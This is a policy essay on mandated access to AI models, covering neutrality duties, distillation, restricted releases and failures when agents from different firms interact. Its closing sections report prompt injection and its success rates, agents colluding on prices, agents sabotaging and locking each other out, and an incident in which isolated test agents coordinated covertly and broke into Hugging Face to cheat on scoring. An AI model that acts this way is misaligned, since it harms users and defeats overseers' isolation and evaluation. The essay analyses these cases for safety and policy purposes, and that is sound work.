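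Separating models from applications would have one safety advantage, because a developer without a coding product would have less reason to invent a safety excuse for refusing to sell model access to a coding company. Separation would not have changed the OpenAI or xAI cases, where the companies competed in models. MacCarthy opposes banning developers from the application market because they bring unusual skills to it, especially in coding. He prefers a rule against unreasonable discrimination.

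*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson and Celani, 2026) proposes neutrality duties only for a developer that meets three conditions. Other companies' products must rely on its model and be hard to switch to another model, the developer must compete with those products, and it must be able to harm them by means other than price, such as slower answers or withheld features. The paper also proposes keeping records of which outside services a model selects when it acts for a user, so that an auditor can check whether it favours the developer's own.

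Their audit compares the service a developer gives its own products with the service it gives similar customers, for the same region, type of request and paid service tier. It flags any gap of more than about 15% that lasts for seven days and has no documented, objective explanation. One measure is the delay that 95% of requests stay under. If that were 2.0 seconds for the developer's own coding agent and 2.4 seconds for a rival's, the developer would have to explain the 20% gap if it lasted seven days. Another measure is how often the developer denies requests.

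This method exposes quiet discrimination better than the sample statute does, and it allows differences based on objective risk. Its weakness is that the developer defines much of the risk. A security company's requests will trip safety filters more often than a recipe app's, so an auditor would have to compare the security company with the developer's own security tools, if there are any. Besanson and Celani offer the 15% figure as an example of a practical threshold and have not tested it on real traffic.

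EU competition law already allows authorities to order a dominant company to supply a rival. Zapata Sevilla (2024), in *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets*, argues that authorities should have to meet a strict standard before doing so with AI models. He wants to preserve large companies' incentive to invest, and expects open-source models to meet some of the demand. He also points to telecommunications, where regulation meant to open the market was still expanding after more than 20 years. He thinks access problems are likely only with the most capable models that serve a broad range of users.

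Under the EU Court of Justice's 1998 *Bronner* judgment, a dominant company generally has to supply a rival only if the rival cannot compete without the input. But in its *Android Auto* judgment of February 2025, after Zapata Sevilla wrote, the Court dropped that requirement for platforms a dominant company built for other firms to use. A model that a developer already sells through an API seems to fit that description. The Court also accepted that a company may refuse access that would compromise the platform's security or integrity. As with the Digital Markets Act, it is uncertain whether this exception would cover harm to people outside the platform, such as the victims of a cyberattack. An authority would also have to prove that the developer is dominant, which would be difficult while three developers share most of the market.

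The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models with "systemic risk", and two scholars have suggested using that category as a proxy for market power. Zapata Sevilla considers the proxy reasonable but imperfect, with no legal basis in competition law. Using it to trigger a duty to sell would be bad for safety, because the developers of the models that legislators consider most dangerous would be the first required to supply them to rivals.

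### Whether customers can simply switch

A refusal to sell model access does little damage to competition if the customer can use another model. MacCarthy argued in March 2026 that coding companies had alternatives, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offered equally capable models and cheap open-weight models were available from China. This weakens the case for a duty to sell, but he still favours one because all three American developers reserve the right to exclude competitors and might all do so.

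Ramzanali and Rajan reply that customers can still be abused even if the market leader keeps changing. OpenAI had half of business spending on model access at the end of 2023 and 27% two years later, when Anthropic had 40%. Ramzanali and Rajan suggest that such a market may be a "serial monopoly", in which each leader exploits its position for a few months. That could ruin a startup whose product depends on the newest model, though it seems less of a threat to one that already lets users choose among several models. Users may lose that choice if a model developer buys the startup. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) note in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* that SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, signalled that it would probably buy Cursor.

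Refusing to sell prevents little harm if the customer can switch to an equally capable model, and it may push an honest startup towards an open-weight model that nobody monitors. If no other model is nearly as capable, the refusal may prevent a great deal of harm, but the customer also has the strongest competition complaint. A duty to sell would therefore matter most for models with rare capabilities, which developers also have the most reason to withhold if those capabilities are dangerous.

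### Neutrality compared with a duty to deal

A duty to deal depends on whether rivals need the model, and it could force a developer to sell something it had never offered to anyone. A neutrality rule normally binds only a company that already sells access, because it concerns how the company treats one customer compared with another. It would not normally apply to a developer that uses a new model solely for its own research. US antitrust courts have been reluctant to impose duties to deal since *Trinko*. A duty to deal is more dangerous for safety than a neutrality rule because it could override a decision not to release a model at all.

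The sample statute does not fully separate the two. It bans discrimination in "version availability" and counts businesses the developer owns as customers. If Anthropic put an unreleased model into Claude Code, rival coding companies that already bought other Claude models could demand that model too. Companies that had never bought access might have no claim, because the statute protects "customers", whereas the accompanying paper refers to "customers and potential customers". Some developers might respond by selling only finished applications, which would leave outside companies worse off than they are now.

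Congress could reduce these problems by applying the rule to each model only after its developer puts that model on general sale. A developer could then test a dangerous model with a few partners without having to supply everyone. But it could also abuse this freedom by calling its best model "restricted" for years while using it in its own products. Congress could require a developer that does this to justify the restriction to a regulator at set intervals, with evidence about what the model can do.

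## Would forced access spread dangerous capabilities?

Some of the models that competitors most want to buy could also do the most harm if misused. A mandate might spread a dangerous capability if a new customer misuses the model, if a customer trains another model on the original's answers (distillation), or if the weights are published or stolen. A developer can still do a lot about misuse of its API, much less about a distilled copy, and almost nothing once others have the weights.

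### Misuse by a new customer

If the law makes a developer sell access to a company it would rather refuse, the usual safeguards of an API still work. The developer loses some freedom to choose its customers, and how much it loses depends on the exceptions in the law.

Customers already misuse closed models without any mandate. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a hacking group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code to carry out most of the steps in attacks on about 30 organisations, a few of which succeeded. Anthropic's safeguards did not prevent the attacks, but it closed the accounts it had identified and warned the affected organisations. It could not have cut the group off this way if the group had been running downloaded weights.

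Competitors are riskier customers than most because they usually have customers of their own. A coding company that buys access puts the model in its product, so the developer sees the company's traffic but may not know who made each request. A law could require any company that wants compulsory access to identify its users, label each one consistently in the traffic, and cut off those the developer reports for misuse. Open banking is somewhat similar because each outside company must identify itself to the bank.

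A duty to sell model access would directly let outsiders use a frontier model. A strong rule on agent protocols might do so indirectly, because a firm that had to accept requests from any agent could end up answering strangers with its own frontier model. Opening a phone to rival assistants would add little risk and portability would add none, because neither lets outsiders use a frontier model.

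### Distillation into another model

In distillation, a developer sends ordinary requests to a strong "teacher" model, keeps the useful answers and trains a "student" model on them. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, describes a small example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A cap on the number of requests would probably not have stopped them, because many ordinary customers send far more than that.

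The teacher's refusals offer some protection, since a student can't learn from answers the teacher never gave. But they don't block skill at programming or planning, because nearly all uses of those skills are harmless. The student's developer then decides whether to add any refusals. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the large American developers, warns in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that distillation can copy core capabilities "without necessarily replicating the accompanying safety measures". Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) goes further and calls illicitly distilled models unlikely to keep the safeguards. The teacher's developer can't monitor the student or withdraw it.

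Anthropic has made the most detailed allegations about scale.

| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Nearly 29 million | June 2026 |

Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts behind the first three campaigns. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* that Anthropic told US senators Alibaba's lab had used another 25,000 between April and June. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so none of this access was authorised.

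In September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued a joint advisory accusing those four companies, plus StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of words that models process) since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

Some details in the advisory are hard to accept as written. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, eight months after DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek may have used it for a later version of V3. The agencies also state that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert had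 earlier concluded from the timing that Fable 5 probably had no impact on Kimi K3. The agencies may have evidence they did not publish, but these problems are a reason to be cautious about their stronger claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development.

### How much distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* also describes distillation as only a partial factor, and the AI researcher Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, thinks ending it would not badly hamper Chinese developers. Both sides have interests at stake. Anthropic supports export controls on chips and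 argues that distillation hides how well those controls work, while Chinese companies would rather have their progress credited to their own engineering.

The most useful estimate, from *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026), is that distillation may let a developer reach broadly similar capabilities with several times less computing power, but probably doesn't make up for having ten times less. Epoch AI called its evidence patchy. Some of it comes from small models that learned from DeepSeek's R1. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 92.8% on a mathematics test, against R1's 97.3%, but only 49.1% on a test of graduate-level science, against R1's 71.5%. Lambert adds that distillation matters most early in post-training, the stages that follow a model's initial training, and that a developer must still do much more work afterwards, including reinforcement learning, in which the model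 improves by trial and error.

Distillation therefore probably explains some, but not all, of China's progress. For misuse, though, the mathematics result is more worrying than the overall estimate, because it suggests a narrow skill can be much easier to copy than general ability. An attacker who wants a model for one kind of intrusion doesn't need it to be good at science.

Chinese military researchers have already used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train their own systems, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

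### Joint detection and the law on distillation

Each developer sees only its own traffic, so a campaign that uses several companies' models may look smaller to each of them than it is. Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats (*FMF Information-Sharing*). By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the forum to detect distillation that broke their terms (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China*, 2026). Anthropic also shares technical indicators with cloud providers and the authorities. None of these companies has published figures on how much this sharing has prevented, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, considers the current defences inadequate.

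A neutrality rule would complicate this work. If three competitors exchange warnings about a customer and then all cut it off, the customer could reasonably suspect a boycott, especially if it trains models itself. The developers would need legal protection for sharing evidence of distillation, and the customer would need a way to challenge a false accusation.

A duty to sell would permit distillation only if it also overrode the contract terms against training rival models. Some investors, including Sequoia Capital, want roughly that for American companies, so that they can learn from models like Claude directly and lawfully. Sequoia's *America's Open-Model Paradox* points out that Thinking Machines, an American developer, could lawfully use data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to train its Inkling model, but could not have used GPT or Claude in the same way. If the Chinese model had itself learned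 from Claude, the American company would be getting some of Claude's abilities indirectly.

That is a fair complaint about competition, but any permission to distil would need a limit. A licensed American company could distil a frontier model for a legitimate purpose and then publish the result, making it available to everyone, including companies the law had excluded. If Congress wanted to allow distillation, it could require the buyer to keep the distilled model's weights private, or to have them tested before publishing them. So far Congress is moving towards tighter control. In April 2026 a House committee unanimously passed a bill to identify, punish and deter distillation by foreign "entities of concern", according to CNAS. Chinese critics see the campaign against distillation as commercial protection. A memo from Fudan University argues that the campaign serves to keep access to frontier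 AI aligned with American interests.

### Publication and theft of weights

Once a model's weights are published, the only safeguard left is its built-in refusals, which users can train away. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* cites a February 2026 analysis that found Russian military developers were adapting Chinese open-weight models for use in Ukraine. They ran the models on computers cut off from outside networks, so neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek could stop them, even if it wanted to.

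A law that required publication would open this route to everyone at once. Theft gives the weights to fewer people, though they are likely to be the ones with the worst intentions. The risk of theft grows with the number of places that store a copy. Selling API access doesn't create new copies, so a duty to sell it adds little risk. Requiring developers to let rival cloud companies host their models would add more, because each host would need its own copy and the weakest host's security would determine how easy the model was to steal.

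### Restricted release

In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale because the model was much better at hacking than its predecessors. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws. It was less clear that the model was much better in practice at finding them. The first finding supports the decision to restrict the model, since attackers need to exploit flaws. There is more doubt about how much the programme helped defenders, who mostly need to find flaws so that they can fix them.

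A duty to supply would have interfered with the Glasswing programme. A security company outside the programme could have demanded access to the model because a competitor had it, and Anthropic would have had to defend its choice of partners in the first weeks, when it knew least about what the model could do. An exemption for models not yet on general sale would avoid this.

That exemption fits Claude Mythos 5.2 less well. Anthropic released it in November 2026 alongside Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same model with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Anyone can buy Fable, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A competitor could argue that the model is already on general sale and Anthropic is withholding the better version. To rule out that argument, a statute would have to treat a model without its safeguards as a separate product.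 But an application process is easier to reconcile with equal treatment than a hand-picked list, because Anthropic can write down its criteria and a regulator can check whether it applies them to everyone.

A duty to supply could also conflict with a government's own restrictions. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the government's powers over releases as a licensing system in practice. Congress could give export orders priority over any American neutrality law, but not over a European one. A developer ordered to supply under European law might therefore have to break one government's rules to obey the other's, unless the European order suspended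 the duty during a foreign ban.

The withdrawal also shows how much control a developer keeps while it holds the weights. Customers lost access to two models for 19 days, and nobody had to retrieve any copies. This presumably seriously inconvenienced companies that had built products on the models, some of which may have been using them for defence.

### Defenders outside the programme

Critics of restricted release say it protects the chosen partners and leaves everyone else exposed. A hospital in Kenya or a volunteer who maintains widely used software may need help more than a large American company does, but is less likely to know how to apply or to pass the vetting. If attackers get a similar model from another source, people outside the programme will be unprepared.

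Giving partners access can protect people without it, because when a partner fixes a flaw in common software, everyone who installs the update benefits. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that the project behind Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month, and that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever (Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But the benefit doesn't reach organisations that use custom software or install updates late. Attackers can also learn from a published repair where the flaw was.

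The complaint is strongest for software maintainers, who can use a capable model directly, and programmes like Glasswing should probably admit more of them. A general duty to supply is a poor way to do that, because volunteers with no money still couldn't pay, and the companies best placed to enforce it would be Anthropic's competitors.

Restricting access also delays the spread of dangerous capabilities only for a limited time. Epoch AI thinks keeping the most powerful models for select customers would make it harder for other developers to keep up through distillation. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that losing access would be only a temporary setback, and mainly for the smaller Chinese companies. Both can be right, and a delay of several months is still useful if defenders use the time.

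### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall, and in April 2026 it described the lag as roughly constant. In a separate comparison, it found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. This second gap is between countries, but the best open-weight models are now Chinese, so it gives some idea of how long a capability stays available only through an API.

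These figures may understate the lag in practice. They come from benchmarks, and Epoch AI notes that developers may tune distilled models to do well on particular tests. They also compare open-weight models only with publicly known models, and developers may have stronger unreleased ones. Even so, if anyone restricts a model because of a dangerous skill, people will probably be able to download something similar within about a year, unless open-weight developers change what they release.

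### Attackers with cheap open models

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC), is about software that lets AI agents carry out attacks. Most of this software was originally made for testing an organisation's own defences. One of the tools was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to the wide availability of this software, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

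The NCSC also found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The agents are faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale. They are also noisy, so for now they are easy to detect.

This is the best public evidence that open-weight models contribute to real harm, but the NCSC did not separate attacks that used them from attacks that used resold access to closed models, so nobody can tell from its findings how many would still have happened without open-weight models. The findings weaken the complaint about restricted release, because most victims needed better basic security far more than they needed Mythos.

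### The marginal risk argument since 2024

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that critics of open models should measure marginal risk, meaning the harm an open model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools, after allowing for existing defences. For example, an open model might help someone write a phishing email or look up a pathogen, but so might a search engine or a closed model. They reviewed research on several kinds of misuse and found that most of it did not establish the marginal risk.

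That was a sensible demand in early 2024, when the models could do little that a patient person with a search engine could not. The answer now depends on what counts as marginal risk. The NCSC found no new kinds of attack, but its findings suggest that the added risk is real if more numerous and cheaper attacks count, though some of that risk comes from resold access to closed models. Such attacks should count, because a hospital that gets ten times as many competent attacks is in more danger even if each attack uses an old technique.

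The comparison also becomes less useful when developers repeat it for each release, because each open-weight model becomes part of the baseline for the next. If each of ten releases makes an attack 10% cheaper than the one before, no single release looks alarming, but together they cut the cost by about 65%. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, would show the total reduction.

There is no similar record of incidents for biological weapons, but the relevant comparison has probably changed there too. When a closed model has strong biology safeguards and an open-weight model of similar ability does not, an attacker can get help from the open model that the closed model's safeguards would block. The open model adds more when those safeguards work well.

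### How risk grows with the number of holders

A calculation shows why the number of people with a dangerous capability matters. A holder is anyone who can use the capability without another party's supervision. Suppose each of *n* holders has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year, by malice or carelessness. If the holders are independent, the chance that none of them causes a catastrophe that year is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

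| Yearly chance per holder | 5 holders | 100 holders | 1,000 holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 63% | Almost 100% |

If each holder's yearly risk *p* is 0.1%, the total yearly risk is 0.5% with five holders and 9.5% with 100. Nobody knows the true value of *p*, so these figures are only illustrative.

Independence, meaning that one holder's catastrophe makes another's no more or less likely, is doubtful for AI because many holders might run copies of the same model with the same flaw. If half of each holder's 0.1% risk came from a shared cause that struck everyone or no one, the chance of at least one catastrophe among 100 holders would be about 4.9% instead of 9.5%. If all of the risk were shared, 100 holders would be no more likely than one to have a catastrophe, though the catastrophe might be much larger.

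The formula also assumes that every holder is equally dangerous. If 99 holders each had a 0.01% chance and one had a 5% chance, the total would be 5.9%, and most of it would come from that one holder. This is an argument for judging a mandate more by the most dangerous customer it would admit than by the number of customers.

Wider access could also lower *p* by helping defenders. For 100 holders to be as safe as five, *p* would have to fall about twentyfold, from 0.1% to 0.005%. A drop that large is conceivable for a particular software flaw, since one repair can protect millions of computers, but it seems much less likely for a pathogen, because vaccines take months to make and distribute. Even in cybersecurity, an NCSC official quoted by Martin expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

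Different kinds of mandate affect *n* very differently. Requiring companies to open phones or let users move their chat histories leaves it unchanged. Customers who buy API access aren't full holders, because the developer can watch and stop them. They may become holders through distillation, though usually of a weaker capability. Publishing the weights makes everyone with the necessary hardware a holder. The calculation leaves out the danger that a small number of holders might abuse their power. It also treats *p* as fixed, although competition might raise it by encouraging developers to rush.

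### Small models for research

Outside researchers need to examine a model's internal workings to test many safety methods, and an API doesn't let them. *Position* proposes a narrower form of access, in which developers would have to publish a small "analog" model within one to three months of releasing each frontier model. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters as the frontier model and be trained on the same data. An analog with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000, according to the proposal.

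The proposal depends on findings from the small model holding for the large one. In one experiment it cites, researchers planted a hidden trigger for bad behaviour in several models. They developed a correction on a model with 0.5 billion parameters and transferred it to models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion, where the trigger's success rate fell from nearly 100% to under 5%. Another team transferred adjustments from models with 1 billion or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion. These results are encouraging, but the larger model was at most eight times the size of the smaller one. A frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog, and *Position* accepts that large models may behave in ways that small ones don't.

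The proposal is also inconsistent about how capable the analogs would be. It says they would be too limited to compete with the frontier model, but elsewhere cites methods that shrink models with less than 2% loss of capability. The small models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 suggest that an analog could perform nearly as well as the original on some tasks. R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, so the version with 32 billion falls just inside the 5% limit. That version scored 94.3% on the same mathematics test, compared with 97.3% for R1. An analog that good would be useful to researchers, but it would also give every competitor a lawful distilled copy that nobody could recall.

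Some of the proposed safeguards would not work on published weights. For example, anyone running the model on their own computer could easily leave out the output filters. The delay of up to three months and the security evaluation before release are more useful, provided that a failed evaluation can stop the release. A limit on dangerous capabilities would be better than a limit on size, since a model 5% the size of a very large one could be more capable than last year's frontier model. Developers should be free to leave hazardous biology out of the analog's training data, which the current requirement for identical data would prevent. Researchers who need the omitted material could study a fuller version on the developer's computers, where the developer would keep the weights and could end access.

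## Does connecting different firms' AI systems cause failures or contain them?

A mandate could reduce safety even if it spread no dangerous capability, because connected systems might fail in ways that separate ones would not. This risk is greatest for AI agents because they act on what other systems send them. But connections can also limit the damage from a failure. For example, a hospital that can switch to another company's model can keep working through an outage. The evidence on groups of agents is new, and it is mostly indirect because researchers have usually built each group from a single developer's model.

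### How an agent reaches tools and other agents

Suppose someone asks an assistant to find a plumber for Thursday and put the visit in their calendar. The calendar company runs an MCP server, a program that offers the calendar's functions to outside assistants. The assistant's application requests a list of tools from this server, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and some fields to fill in. The application passes the list to the AI model, which picks a tool, such as one that finds free time, and fills in the fields. The server then carries out the request and returns the result as more text for the model to read.

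The plumbing company may have its own agent, which the assistant can reach through A2A. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an agent publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do and how to contact it. The assistant reads the card and sends the plumbing agent a task without a person arranging the handover. The plumbing agent might ask for an address and reply with a time and a price. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, neither agent needs access to the other's internal workings. This protects each company's secrets, but the assistant cannot tell how carefully the other agent works or who else will see the address.

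Companies adopted both protocols without a mandate. The MCP project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits in July. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* describes growing business use of A2A and support from the major cloud platforms.

Both protocols rely on trust at several points. The company that runs a server writes its tool descriptions, and a dishonest company could write misleading ones. The November 2025 specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), therefore instructs developers to treat descriptions of tool behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It also requires the user's explicit consent before an application uses any tool. But people who see many consent requests may stop reading them.

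Identity is another weak point. In the July 2026 version of MCP, each request carries the name of the program that sent it, but the program supplies that name itself, so the company receiving the request needs a separate authorisation system to know who is really calling. The new version tightens that system, for instance by forbidding programs from reusing one authorisation service's credentials at another. A2A added signed agent cards in March 2026. As with signed caller ID, the signature can show who issued a card but not whether the agent is any good.

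The hardest problem comes from combining tools. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that users often connect several servers at once, so the risk depends on the whole session rather than any single server. One tool might read private email, another might open web pages that strangers wrote, and another might send messages. Each is reasonably safe alone, but together they could let a stranger's web page make the assistant leak the email. No tool company can see this risk, because each knows only about its own tool. Developers have proposed labels that would let the assistant's application recognise a dangerous combination and stop to ask the user. The labels would help only if the companies applied them honestly.

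### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read, such as a restaurant's menu. This works because the model receives both the user's request and the contents of a web page or email as text, and has no fully reliable way to tell which parts are instructions it should follow. Connecting an agent to more companies exposes it to more text that could hide an attack. This is true even if all the companies are honest, because a company's agent can pass on text from a dishonest customer.

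WASP, a 2025 test by researchers at Meta, put web agents on simulated websites that contained hidden instructions. The agents began to follow the attacker's instructions in 16% to 86% of cases, depending on the agent, but completed the attacker's goal in no more than 17%. The researchers attributed part of this gap to the agents' incompetence, which is poor protection because agents keep improving. In a public competition that year, people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 agents to break their rules, and more than 60,000 succeeded.

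Safeguards make attacks less likely to succeed. In August 2025 Anthropic tried 123 attacks on a version of Claude that operates a web browser. They succeeded 23.6% of the time without new safeguards and 11.2% with them. By November the rate in Anthropic's browser tests was down to about 1% with Claude Opus 4.5. But in a broader test of the same model, about 5% of single attacks worked, and an attacker who could try ten times succeeded about a third of the time. Google's and OpenAI's leading models did worse on that test. Repeated attempts matter for interoperability because an attacker who can reach an agent through many companies gets many chances.

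All of those models are now old. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a newer experiment on a related weakness, how readily an agent believes other agents. An agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four others. One of the four lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that reports might be false. At higher rates of lying, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

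The result is encouraging about newer models, but the agent could detect lies only because it had overlapping reports to compare. An assistant that deals with one plumbing company has no other report to check against. A mandate would also connect strong models with cheap or outdated ones, and an attacker could target the weakest.

### Diffusion of responsibility in teams of agents

Agents can also fail together without being attacked. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine agents running on the same model. In one task, each had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the results show which goal the agents favoured.

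In each team, a manager agent divided the work among eight programmers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older and weaker model, the gap was only about one point. On another task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on a different task.

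Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group tends to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams mostly kept to their assigned parts. They tested the finished program less often than the single agent did and, when they saw that it would harm patients, were more likely to ignore the problem or leave it to another agent. Differences in testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage. The 84% figure is less certain than the gap because an AI model classified the agents' behaviour from their records. The explanation fits the news recommender less well.

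Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and to add a safety lead, an agent that was responsible for the whole system's safety and could change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to about the level of a single agent.

That remedy would be hard to use between companies. A bank would not let a shop's agent rewrite the bank's software, and there may be no manager with authority over both. The companies could more easily agree on a written specification, but a specification alone helped only modestly and inconsistently. Contracts and liability rules may have to replace some of the safety lead's functions. Separately, governments have begun to study the problem. In August 2026 Australia's industry department published *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and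 colleagues, 2026), which sets out a framework for agents that work across organisations.

### When each user has a separate agent

Agents from different companies will often serve people who want different things. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this in 77 scenarios with five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. It compared one agent that served everyone with a team in which each user had their own agent. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings, as a percentage of the best possible result.

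| Shared resource | One agent for everyone | Separate agents that can communicate | Separate agents with the best fix tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' overnight AI budget | 64% | 30% | Better at every team size |
| Machines that test code before a release | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| A clinic's full calendar | 84% | 71% | 95% |

In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips. The single agent honoured a particular user's request, such as eating early because of medication, about twice as often as the separate agents. The separate agents often overrode one another's changes, and in more than half of the Claude teams' runs, agents made up at least one claim about a person.

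Larger teams were also less active. As teams that shared the AI budget grew from four agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

Many people already have separate agents without a mandate, so the more useful comparison is between separate agents that can communicate and ones that can't. With the shared budget, communication raised Opus 5's result from 7% to 30%. At the clinic, it lowered the result from 81% to 70% on the runs that Paliskara and colleagues could compare directly. The clinic's agents could already see a shared calendar and patient notes, which may explain why they did well without messages. Communication seems most useful when agents have no other way to learn what the others need.

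One of the fixes would work well between companies. In the meal and trip scenarios, the agent that placed the order had nearly always received the important request but often had not read it yet. The researchers repeated failed runs with a rule in the ordering system that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these repeated runs honoured the request, compared with 46% of those repeated without the rule. The company that runs a shared service can impose such a rule on every agent without controlling any of them. A law on agent protocols should let companies do this, provided they apply the same rule to their own agents.

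These tests used only one model per team, so they don't show what happens when different developers' agents meet. But OpenAI's and Alibaba's agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Anthropic's Opus 5 never did. If Opus 5 agents shared a budget with the others, their users might lose out. However, an Anthropic model judged whether the agents had permission, and the researchers did not check its judgements against people's.

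Anthropic created a more direct conflict by telling three copies of one model to each rewrite the same software in a different programming language, without telling any of them about the others. The agents assumed the others were deliberately obstructing them and responded with sabotage and malicious code. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended with one agent locking out the others or did not end at all. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, often after the agents left messages explaining their instructions. In some of those runs, one agent had locked out the others before the truce.

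Communication between agents can also do harm in markets. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers, each with the goal of maximising its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They matched each other's public prices to the penny even without one, so removing the channel would not have restored competition.

### Coordination without a protocol

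The most serious known failure of a group of agents involved agents from a single firm. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a report by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could cheat. The report attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and describes an unreleased OpenAI model as the main one involved.

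The incident shows a danger of coordination between agents, but not of interoperability between firms. The agents left messages for one another by creating folders in a store of software packages that they all used, not through A2A or anything like it, so a ban on agent protocols would not have stopped them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* adds that there is currently no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the attack, which resembles the diffusion of responsibility in the sepsis experiment.

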